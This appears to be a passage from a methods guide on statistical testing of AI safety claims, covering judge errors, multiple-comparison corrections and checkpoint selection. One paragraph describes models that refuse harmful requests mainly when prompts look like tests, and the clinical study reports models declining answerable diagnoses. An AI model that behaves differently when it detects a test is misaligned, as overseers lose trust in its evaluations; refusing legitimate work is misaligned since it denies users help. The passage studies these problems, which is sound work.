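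Measuring the variation between training runs does not replace calculating the uncertainty from the test questions, so papers about a method should report both, as Yuan did. A random seed for generating answers affects each question separately, so the effects tend to average out over a long test, but a training seed changes the whole model and can shift many answers in the same direction. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more statistically significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark, but fewer on another.

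A claim about a training method also covers only the starting model that the researchers used. Eight safety-trained versions of one model show how much the results vary between training runs on that model, but they provide little evidence about the method's effect on a different one.

### When no harmful answer appears

Safety tests sometimes find no harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, and n trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Zero harmful answers in 1,000 trials therefore rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the bound is about 3.7/n, or 0.37% for 1,000 trials.

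Even with a bound of 0.3%, a model that receives a million such requests could give 3,000 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no harmful answers.

A rule that allows no harmful answers also fails many models that meet the standard. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the developer runs 3,000 trials, a model whose true rate is half the threshold has only a 22% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 19,400 trials and a rule that allows up to 12 harmful answers.

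*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided test against a threshold set in advance. It derives exact tests and power curves, along with a sequential test that checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. The paper also applies its methods to published data and finds that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

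A low upper bound on the new model's rate of harmful answers does not show that it is safer than the comparator. If neither model gives a harmful answer in 1,000 trials, both have the same bound and there is no evidence of improvement. Suppose the comparator's rate is 1 in 1,000 and the new method halves it. If the two models rarely fail on the same request, a superiority test with an alpha of 0.025 and 90% power needs about 63,000 requests. Harder prompts are usually more practical, as they are when scores on a benchmark are already near the maximum, but the claim then covers only prompts of that kind.

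Repeated answers to one prompt do not count as separate trials when estimating the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. If 50 prompts with 20 answers each produce no harmful answers, the cautious upper bound on that share is 3/50, or 6%.

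## How scoring errors distort the two halves differently

The calculations so far assume the scoring is correct. But a program or another language model (an LLM judge) does most of the scoring, and both make mistakes. If the mistakes are equally common for the two models being compared, they make a safety gain harder to show and a loss of usefulness easier to miss.

### Equal errors shrink the difference

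Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers as right or wrong. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it marks as right. Specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to show that raw scores tend to be too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, subtracting one score from the other removes the constant term:

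measured change = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true change.

The factor in brackets, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, J is 0.7. If the comparator's true accuracy is 80% and the new model's is 77.5%, the judge's scores will average 76% and 74.25%. The true loss of 2.5 points appears as 1.75, which is inside a 2-point margin, so the new model is almost certain to pass on a large enough test.

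On the safety side, sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. With the same error rates, a fall in harmful answers from 20% to 10% is measured as a fall of only 7 points. The test that needed about 140 prompts in the previous section now needs about 780, if the judge's errors on the two models' answers are independent. However, a safety method with no effect still produces an average measured change of zero, so the risk of a false claim stays at 2.5%.

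The non-inferiority test lacks this protection because its null hypothesis is a loss as large as the margin, and a true loss of 2 points appears as only 1.4 points. The table shows the effect on a test with a 2-point margin, a one-sided alpha of 0.025, a comparator with 80% accuracy and a true discordance rate of 0.12.

| Questions | No loss: passes with perfect scoring | No loss: passes with this judge | 2-point loss: passes with perfect scoring | 2-point loss: passes with this judge |
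|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,150 | 90% | 58% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 7,000 | over 99% | 90% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 20,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 2.5% | 37% |

The judge's random errors also make the models appear to disagree more often, which raises the measured discordance rate from 0.12 to about 0.27. On a small test, this extra noise causes many models that have lost nothing to fail. Adding questions solves that problem but makes a model with an unacceptable loss more likely to pass. *The effects of outcome misclassification and measurement error* (Kim and Goldberg, 2001) similarly found that such errors do not always favour a finding of equivalence in drug trials, and that their effect depends on the error rates and the true treatment effect.

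Drug trials have a similar problem when patients do not take their assigned treatment. If 10% of patients in each group switch to the other group's drug, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that when 10% of participants cross over, the chance of a false non-inferiority claim can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Of the 100 non-inferiority trials they reviewed, 38 reported non-adherence in more than 10% of participants, and 86 concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior. A software fault that sends some of a test's requests to the wrong model would shrink the difference between the models in the same way.

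### Errors that favour one model

Safety training often changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, and the change in style may affect a judge's scores. Suppose both models give harmful answers to 20% of prompts. The judge flags 90% of the comparator's harmful answers but only 70% of the new model's, because the new model begins with an apology. It also wrongly flags 5% of each model's harmless answers. The comparator's harm score is then 22% and the new model's is 18%. The new model is no safer, but with enough prompts the 4-point difference will be statistically significant. Errors that differ between the models in this way can produce a false result on either half of the claim.

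*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested judges for this weakness by adding an apology to the start of an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the study found that surface features, particularly apologetic language, can flip a judge's safety preferences by up to 98%. Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a reasonable clue that an answer is safe, but it misleads when a safety-trained model apologises and then gives the harmful answer.

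A judge can also rank two systems correctly and still get the size of the difference wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared how an LLM judge and a human rated raw decompiled code and versions that a language model had tidied up. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs, but the gap between the judge's average scores was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Nearly all the disagreement was over the raw code. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the study can't show which of them was wrong. Even so, agreement on rankings is not enough to validate a judge for a non-inferiority test, because the test depends on the size of the difference.

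### A safety prompt for medical questions

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured both safety and helpfulness, and checked the safety judge against doctors. It compared each model under a standard prompt with the same model under a safety prompt, which told it to list the evidence present and missing, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it was not. The safety endpoint was unsafe overconfidence, defined as giving a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient or contradictory information without stating the uncertainty or asking for what is missing.

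Four models each answered the same 300 cases with a standard prompt and with a safety prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labeled 49.3% of the standard-prompt answers and 24.7% of the safety-prompt answers as unsafely overconfident, a reduction of 24.7 percentage points (95% interval 21.8 to 27.7).

When Claude Sonnet 5, a judge from another company, scored the same pairs, the reduction was only 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges scored, the first judge alone flagged 1,147 as unsafe and the second alone flagged 15. The gap between the judges' unsafe rates varied by model: it was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but less than 5 for Grok 4.3.

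Doctors who did not know which model or prompt had produced an answer mostly agreed with the second judge. They sided with it in all 46 cases where only the first judge flagged an answer and the doctors could decide. On a separate sample chosen to include more unsafe answers, the first judge had a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55. The sensitivity is based on only six unsafe answers, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.00.

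These figures show that the first judge's error rates differed between the two prompts. With a specificity of 0.55, it would flag 45% of answers even if none were unsafe, but it flagged only 24.7% of those written with the safety prompt. It must have raised false alarms less often on those answers than on the doctors' sample, which included answers from models told to commit to a diagnosis. In another sample, balanced across models and prompts, the doctors rated 6.7% of answers unsafe while the judge flagged 44%. Much of the measured reduction is therefore probably a reduction in false alarms.

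Afrasyab also tested whether the judge was simply rewarding the safety prompt's section headings, such as "EVIDENCE MISSING". Two control prompts used the same headings. One asked for a clinical answer without telling the model either to hold back or to commit, and the other told it to commit to a definite answer. On the 480 pairs of model and case used for this comparison, the judge flagged these shares of answers:

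| Prompt | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Headings only | 37.7% |
| Headings and instruction to hold back (the safety prompt) | 22.9% |
| Headings and instruction to commit | 79.8% |

The headings can't explain the whole effect, because the same headings accompanied both the lowest and the highest rate. But the controls don't rule out that the judge scores cautious wording more favorably, since the instructions also change the wording. The share of answers asking for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%, which is better evidence of a real change. The models became less overconfident, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

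The loss of usefulness is much clearer. On 330 pairs of answers to cases with complete information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and the models declined to give a diagnosis in 46.4% of answers, up from 12.7%. Afrasyab set no margin and reported no interval for the loss, but even if the paired answers differed in correctness as often as these two accuracies allow, a 95% interval that treats the pairs as independent would put the loss between about 22 and 38 points. The claim that the prompt makes these models safer and no less useful is false for the four models together, though this is less clear for some of them separately.

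| Model | Fall in unsafe overconfidence, in points (95% interval) | Change in correct diagnoses, in points | Safer and no less useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 (13.3 to 25.3) | −2 | Possible, but not shown |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 (37.0 to 49.0) | −7 | Not shown, and a loss is likely |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 (2.0 to 10.7) | −10 | Not shown, and a loss is likely |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 (24.0 to 36.3) | −58 | No |

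Afrasyab calls the accuracy loss for GPT-5.5 near zero, but the sample is too small to establish that. If GPT-5.5 had answered 100 of the cases and lost two diagnoses, with no other change, an exact 95% interval would still include a loss of 7 points. The pooled loss of 30 points is also a poor summary. The four models' losses average about 19 points when weighted equally, so Gemini must account for more than 40% of the 330 pairs.

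The paper describes Gemini's safety gain as small, although at 30 points it was the second largest. Gemini declined to give a diagnosis in 82% of the cases with complete information, and the safety endpoint counts declining as safe. GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge of which diagnoses were correct, and no doctor checked its decisions, so the losses for individual models are provisional.

Changing the judge doesn't always alter a comparison this much. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests with some parts translated into another language. In a pilot, a second judge raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the estimated effect of translating the harmful part of the request changed only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. The second judge was stricter throughout, so most of the difference in strictness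 cancelled out in the comparison. Such cancellation is less likely when a safety method changes the style of the answers, as it did in the clinical study.

### When the scorer changes

Programs that check answers against a key can be just as unreliable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* scored one set of outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. One scoring rule gave 23.2% accuracy and another gave 56.6%. The stricter rule rejected 617 answers because it could not find a number in the expected format, but a different program marked 336 of those as correct. The model often wrote a dollar sign before the number, which the stricter rule did not accept.

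If the more lenient rule is right, the strict one has a sensitivity of about 0.41. Two models that used the dollar sign equally often could differ by 4 points in true accuracy but only 1.6 points in score. If safety training happened to stop a model from writing the dollar sign, its accuracy would seem to rise by as much as 33 points. Yuan corrected a similar scoring error, which counted "1" and "Item 1" as different answers.

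An LLM judge's scoring can also change when its developer releases a new version. Besides the Mistral-Small update that gave nearly every research proposal the same score, Zhang and Yang tested two other updates. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built set of proposals, but on a broader set the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A developer who compares a new model's score from Qwen 3.6 with an old model's score from Qwen 3.5 could mistake the judge's leniency for preserved usefulness.

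Zhang and Yang divide such changes in a judge's scores into three types and propose a check of about 200 judge calls on examples of known quality to tell them apart. If all scores move up or down together, the developer can recalibrate them. If the order of the answers changes more than it does between repeat runs of one version, the developer must score everything again. If the judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the developer shouldn't use that judge. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the check then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

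The simplest protection when comparing two models is to freeze the scorer. The developer saves the judge's exact version, its instructions and the code that extracts answers, and uses them to score both models. The developer should also save both models' answers, so that a replacement judge can score them all if the old version becomes unavailable. Freezing keeps the scorer the same for both models but does not make it accurate.

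### Correcting scores with human labels

If people label a sample of answers, a developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct its scores. Solving the earlier equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the first example, this turns the scores of 76% and 74.25% back into accuracies of 80% and 77.5%. A developer can get the same protection by keeping the raw scores and shrinking the margin. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment to the threshold for a single model's failure rate. For a difference between two models with the same error rates, the adjustment shrinks a 2-point margin to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points. The smaller margin and the judge's extra noise together raise the number of questions needed from 3,150 to about 14,300.

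The correction also adds uncertainty, because the judge's error rates are estimated from a sample. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide, even with unlimited test questions. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J, so the uncertainty is larger for a weaker judge.

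If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models, the developer can estimate one J for both and divide the measured difference by it. Suppose 100 right and 100 wrong answers give an estimate of 0.7, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 0.8. A measured loss of 1 point then corresponds to a true loss between about 1.2 and 1.7 points, before allowing for the uncertainty from the test questions. But if each model needs its own error rates, 200 labels per model leave the difference uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, which is too imprecise to test a 2-point margin.

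Sharing one correction without checking this assumption can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on biology questions and found that one had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, a shared correction made the more accurate model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. In the clinical study, applying the formula with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.55 gives an unsafe rate of −37% for the safety prompt, which is clearly impossible, but a faulty correction can also give a plausible rate.

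A safer design is to have people score both models' answers to a random sample of the test questions. The estimate of the change in accuracy is then

human-scored change on the sample + λ × (judge-scored change on all questions − judge-scored change on the sample),

where λ is a weight chosen to make the result as precise as possible. This adapts a method called PPI++, which Fiedler found much more stable than a shared correction. It doesn't require equal errors, because the human scores determine the answer on average and the judge only reduces the noise.

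How much labelling this saves depends on the judge's accuracy. A mediocre judge saves little of the work needed to test a small margin properly. In the running example, people would need to score both models' answers to about 3,150 questions without a judge. With the judge from the first example and an unlimited supply of other questions, they would still need to score about 2,460. With a judge that had 98% sensitivity and specificity, they would need to score only about 825.

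### Second judges and blinding

A second judge from another company is a much cheaper check, and in the clinical study it revealed the problem before any doctor read an answer. Developers should name the main judge in advance and report the results from both. A claim that passes under only one judge needs human scoring. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a measure of how well judges told safe from unsafe actions rose only from 0.81 to 0.85 when six judges were combined.

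The choice of endpoint can also reduce errors. Refusal is easier to score than harmful help, although it isn't the same as safety. When Zhou and colleagues had people label 185 answers, the two LLM judges matched the human labels on 182 and 183 answers for whether the model had refused, but on only 178 and 177 for whether it had given useful help with something harmful.

Blinding means hiding from the scorer which model wrote each answer and presenting the answers in random order. It prevents human raters from favouring the model they hope will win. It works less well when the safety-trained model has a recognisable style, which remains visible when the name is hidden. Developers can measure the effect of style by adding that model's typical apology or headings to the comparator's answers and scoring them again. If the scores change, the judge is responding to something other than the content.

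### What better scoring cannot fix

Human scores also contain errors. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of a set of 90 answers because the doctor labelled 87.8% of them unsafe, compared with 5.8% in another set, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of them. The other doctors could not use 21 of the 90 answers, many of which had been cut off. Even accurate scoring can't fix a badly defined endpoint, such as one that counts a response as safe when Gemini refuses to diagnose an answerable case.

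Models that behave differently when they detect a test are a more serious problem. If safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests mainly when they look like test questions, a perfect judge will correctly record fewer harmful answers in the test, but users will see little of the improvement. Human labels can't correct this, because they cover answers from the same test. Comparing the model with the version that had no safety training doesn't remove the error either, since the training may have changed how readily the model recognises a test. Developers can check for the problem by comparing both models on test prompts and on requests from real use, although a model that recognises only some tests may still go undetected.

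## Handling many benchmarks, models and checkpoints

Papers on safety methods usually report many more than two tests. Researchers may apply a method to five models, test each on a dozen benchmarks and choose among 20 checkpoints. The extra tests can make a false claim more likely or a true one harder to show, depending on what the claim requires.

### Is one success enough, or must every test succeed?

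A claim that a model is "safer on at least one of these ten benchmarks" needs a correction for multiple testing because a false positive on any of the ten would appear to support it. The correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. If the method has no effect and each of m independent tests has a one-sided alpha of 0.025, this rate is 1 − 0.975ᵐ without correction.

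Like the co-primary claim, a claim that a model is "no less useful on any of these ten benchmarks" needs no correction for multiple testing, but the model must pass all ten tests. If the tests are independent and each has 90% power, a model that has lost no usefulness passes all m of them with probability 0.9ᵐ, which is about 35% for ten.

| Independent tests | At least one false success, if nothing improved | All pass, at 90% power each | Power each needs for an 80% chance that all pass |
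|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 73% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 59% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 35% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 12% | 98.9% |

Both problems are milder when the tests tend to succeed or fail together.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Hochberg

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides α by the number of tests, m, and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below α/m. The chance of any false claim is then at most the sum of the separate chances, m × α/m = α. The shares of α can be unequal if the plan fixes them in advance. With an α of 0.05 and four endpoints, the most important might get 0.02 and the others 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005.

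Holm's procedure accepts every result that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. Once one result fails, all the remaining results fail too. If a study tests for improvement on four safety benchmarks, with an α of 0.05 for the family, the thresholds are 0.0125, about 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05.

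| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Bonferroni result | Holm limit | Holm result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | Pass | 0.0125 | Pass |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Pass | 0.0167 | Pass |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | Fail | 0.025 | Pass |
| 0.30 | 0.0125 | Fail | 0.05 | Fail |

Holm's procedure finds three improvements and Bonferroni's finds two. Holm's limits are looser, but they still keep the probability of making any false claim to at most α. If k of the m null hypotheses are true, the procedure can have made at most m − k correct claims before its first false one, so the limit at that step is at most α/k. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the k true null hypotheses to have a p-value below α/k, which happens with probability at most k × α/k = α.

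Hochberg's procedure uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. As soon as one passes, it accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's accepts neither result, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Hochberg's accepts both, because 0.04 is below 0.05. The FDA warns that Hochberg's procedure can exceed the error limit when tests are negatively correlated. That could happen with safety methods, since a more cautious model may do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Holm's procedure works under any correlation, so it is the better default.

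Resampling methods gain power by using the correlation between tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that comparisons of language models are usually correlated because the models answer the same questions. In one version, a program shuffles the models' labels within each question thousands of times and records the largest difference in each shuffle. An observed difference counts as statistically significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced a larger one. These methods usually need large samples.

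None of these corrections helps with a claim of "no significant drop". If a developer tests 20 usefulness benchmarks for a difference and applies Bonferroni's correction, a drop counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes real losses easier to miss.

### Testing in a planned order

The fixed-sequence method tests endpoints in an order chosen in advance, each at the full alpha, and stops at the first failure. A false claim requires passing the test at the first endpoint without a real effect. That test has an error rate of alpha, so the chance of any false claim in the sequence is at most alpha. The results depend on the order, however. In an FDA example, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001. The second can't be declared significant because the first failed, although it would have passed under Bonferroni's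 correction.

Gatekeeping applies the same idea to groups of endpoints. In serial gatekeeping, the second group is tested only if every test in the first group succeeds. The second group is then tested at the full alpha, with Holm's procedure or another correction applied within it. In parallel gatekeeping, one success in the first group is enough to allow testing of the second. If the first group used a Bonferroni split, only the alpha from its successful tests carries over to the second.

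Graphical procedures cover all these cases. The researcher draws each hypothesis as a point with a share of alpha, and adds arrows that show where the share goes if the test succeeds. Suppose a plan splits a one-sided alpha of 0.025 into 0.02 for dangerous answers about weapons and 0.005 for harassment, with an arrow in each direction. The p-values are 0.011 for weapons and 0.018 for harassment. Harassment fails at 0.005, but weapons passes at 0.02. That 0.02 then moves to harassment, which passes at 0.025. Holm's procedure is a graph with equal shares and arrows between all the points. The fixed-sequence method starts with all of alpha on the first point.

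### When false discovery rate control is enough

The false discovery rate is the expected share of a study's claims that are false. The usual method for controlling it, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × α/m, and accepts the first i results. It accepts the same three results as Holm's procedure on the four p-values above, but it is usually much more lenient when there are many tests.

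The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a search for leads. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 tests with no real effects produce about three significant results at 0.05, and uses the correction to account for this in an exploratory analysis. A researcher who screens 60 kinds of harmless request for increases in refusals, and plans to retest any that appear, can tolerate a few false leads.

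Controlling the false discovery rate is poorly suited to a headline claim, because easy successes relax the limit for doubtful ones. Suppose a paper tests 20 safety benchmarks and ten have tiny p-values. At a 5% false discovery rate, the next result passes if its p-value is at most 0.0275, whereas Holm's limit is 0.005. A developer could help a weak result pass by adding benchmarks on which the improvement is obvious.

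The rate is also an average over repeated studies, so it doesn't give the share of false results in any one list of findings. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which runs many tests on each model's preferences, describes 5% control as a guarantee that no more than about 5% of the accepted results are expected to be false. But if no real effects exist, every accepted result is false, and the method only ensures that at most 5% of studies in that situation accept any result.

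### Twenty versions of one training method

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and with 19 variants of it, five runs each. Li then compared each variant with plain DPO on accuracy in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because there were 19 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/19 = 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

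Holm's procedure and a 5% false discovery rate both give the same result on the published p-values. At a 10% rate, four variants would count as different from DPO, with ORPO and DPOP better and AlphaPO and SimPO worse.

Li's data do not support the conclusion that practitioners can safely use plain DPO because changing the loss function gains very little. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013 and an uncorrected 95% interval from about +1.3 to +6.9. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With that much variation, five runs give 80% power only for differences of at least about 4.6 points without a correction and about 8 points with one, rather than the 1 point Li states.

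A software fault also stopped the random seed from changing the order of the training data. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five runs, so their spread in accuracy may not reflect how much training really varies. After fixing the fault, Li retrained DPO and three of the variants three times each. One variant, IPO, averaged 52.2% against 49.1% for DPO, with little spread. A t-test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is significant after correcting for the three retrained variants but not after correcting for the original 19.

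As intended, the Bonferroni correction kept Li from announcing a winner whose lead might have been due to chance. To show that no variant is worth using, Li would have needed to rule out gains above a stated margin.

### Which tests belong together

The size of a correction depends on which tests count as one family, and critics argue that researchers often make families too large. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that at least one false positive is practically certain across all the tests behind all FDA decisions, but correcting for all of them would block almost every new drug. They argue that the correction should instead depend on the decision being made. For example, whether women should take a drug depends on its effect in women, not its success in men.

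By the same reasoning, a company that will deploy one particular model doesn't need to correct for the other four in the paper, as long as it chose its model without looking at the results. If it chose that model because the method worked on it, it needs to correct for all five, because the method could have appeared to work on any of them by chance.

Correction also increases the number of questions needed, by a factor of about 2.11 for Bonferroni's correction across 40 pairs of models, according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). Researchers can often avoid much of this increase by making fewer comparisons. Comparing K models with each other takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes. That is 45 tests for ten models, whereas comparing nine new methods with one comparator takes only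 nine.

A published ranking compares every pair of models. Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to all 36 pairs among nine models ranked by MMLU score. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, though all three would have been without the correction. Chandrahas argues that the correction must cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they didn't report.

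Niehaus and colleagues also discuss a looser alpha for claims where every test must pass. With two independent endpoints, each test could use an alpha of √0.025, or about 0.158, and both would pass by chance 2.5% of the time if neither endpoint had a real effect. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable when each effect must be shown separately, as in the joint safety claim.

One suggested way to support a claim of improvement on at least one endpoint is to test all the endpoints together in a single direct test, which can have more power when many of them improve slightly. The test doesn't show which endpoints improved. Some versions, such as the F-test, can also give a significant result because an endpoint got worse, so the researcher has to check the direction of the changes.

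Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails (filters that screen requests before the model sees them) and other defences. They grouped their tests by research question into four families, fixed in advance, and used Holm's procedure at 0.05 within each.

| Question | Tests | Still significant |
|---|---|---|
| Does a defence look better if the test lets it read the request behind a disguised attack? | 12 | 7 |
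| Does a defence reduce harmful answers, compared with no defence? | 24 | 12 |
| Which stage of one defence is responsible for the effect? | 12 | 2 |
| Does a guardrail block different shares of requests in text and in images? | 6 | 3 |

They rejected a single correction for all 54 tests because the four questions are not alternatives to each other. That is reasonable if the paper answers all four, but the chance of at least one false claim in the paper could then approach 19%. The grouping also affects how to read the counts. Only three of the 12 successes in the second family came from the realistic condition in which the defence reads just what the attacker sent.

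In the fourth family, the researchers concluded from two non-significant results that one guardrail had no weakness specific to text or images. This repeats the "no significant drop" mistake, because with 100 prompts per condition and a correction that makes significance harder to reach, the tests could have missed a real weakness. The researchers also note that Holm's procedure doesn't account for hosted models changing between test days.

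### A plan for a typical safety paper

The FDA divides a trial's endpoints into three groups. Primary endpoints decide whether the trial succeeds, secondary endpoints can support further claims, and exploratory endpoints support no claims. A developer can combine this division with serial gatekeeping and a fixed sequence.

| Stage | Claim | One-sided alpha | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Fewer harmful answers | 0.025 | Always |
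| Primary | Loss of usefulness under 2 points | 0.025 | Always |
| Secondary 1 | Loss of usefulness under 1 point | 0.025 | If both primary tests pass |
| Secondary 2 | Fewer harmful answers to disguised requests | 0.025 | If secondary 1 passes |
| Secondary 3 | More useful than the comparator | 0.025 | If secondary 2 passes |
| Exploratory | None; results by topic and language | None | Always |

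If over-refusal has its own margin, it becomes a third primary test. The whole plan has at most a 2.5% chance of producing any false claim.

Suppose both primary tests pass and the secondary p-values, in order, are 0.015, 0.060 and 0.001. The only secondary claim the developer can make is a loss under 1 point, because the sequence stops at 0.060. The list of secondary claims should be short. If the primary tests have 90% power each, the secondary tests have 80% each and all five tests are independent, the developer has only a 41% chance of making the last claim, even if everything in the plan is true.

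Exploratory results need no correction as long as nobody draws conclusions from them. The developer can report that harmful answers to German prompts fell from 8% to 5%, but "the method also works in German" is a conclusion, so it belongs among the secondary endpoints.

Some papers make the joint claim for several models. The p-value for one model's joint claim is the larger of its safety and usefulness p-values, and Holm's procedure can then correct across the models. A claim that the method works on every model tested needs no correction.

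### Choosing a rule for many usefulness benchmarks

A developer with many usefulness benchmarks can set a margin for the average, a margin for each benchmark, or a margin for the average plus a looser limit, or floor, for each benchmark. Suppose ten benchmarks have 1,000 questions each, and the two models' results differ on 12% of the questions. The table gives the chance of passing at a one-sided alpha of 0.025.

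| Rule | No loss on any benchmark | 10-point loss on one benchmark only |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss under 2 points | over 99% | 83% |
| Loss under 2 points on every benchmark | 0.03% | 0% |
| Average loss under 2 points, and loss under 5 on every benchmark | 95% | 0% |

Applying a margin only to the average score across benchmarks requires the fewest questions, but a model that has become much worse at programming can still pass. If the same margin applies to every benchmark separately, even a model that has lost nothing almost always fails. Giving that model an 80% chance of passing would take about 4,700 questions per benchmark, more than many benchmarks have.

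The combined rule is usually the best choice because the average limits small losses spread across many results, while the floors limit a large loss on any single result. Each floor is a non-inferiority test, so the whole confidence interval has to be above it.

A model with no loss can still fail a floor on a small benchmark. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, it would pass a 5-point floor less than half of the time. A developer can pool small benchmarks that measure similar skills, such as several sets of programming problems, and set one floor for the group. The plan should also fix the weights in the average, since the developer could otherwise choose weights that favour the new model.

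Strict margins on every task are practical when there are only a few tasks. Yuan required all three tasks to pass and applied no correction. If any task failed, Yuan planned to drop the general claim and report the tasks separately.

### Choosing a checkpoint or prompt on the test set

A results table often shows only one of the many models a developer tried. Developers choose among checkpoints, standing instructions, and strengths of steering, a method that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. If they choose by test score, the winner probably benefited from luck on that test, so on average its score overstates its true performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

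If candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score among four is on average 1.03 standard errors too high, and the best among 16 is 1.77 too high (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). On a usefulness test with 3,150 questions and 12% disagreement, one standard error is about 0.6 points, so choosing the best of 16 checkpoints hides an average of about 1.1 points of lost usefulness.

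If all 16 candidates have really lost 2 points, exactly the margin, and their errors are independent, the best-scoring one has a 33% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, compared with 2.5% for a single candidate. Candidates usually share some of their error because the developer compares them all with the same model on the same questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the error variance was shared, which would lower the chance to about 19%.

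Selection can bias both halves of the joint claim. If a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest sum of safety and usefulness scores, each measured in standard errors, chance will tend to have inflated both scores. With 16 equally good checkpoints, each of the chosen checkpoint's scores is on average about 1.25 standard errors too high. The safety gain therefore looks larger than it is, and the loss of usefulness looks smaller.

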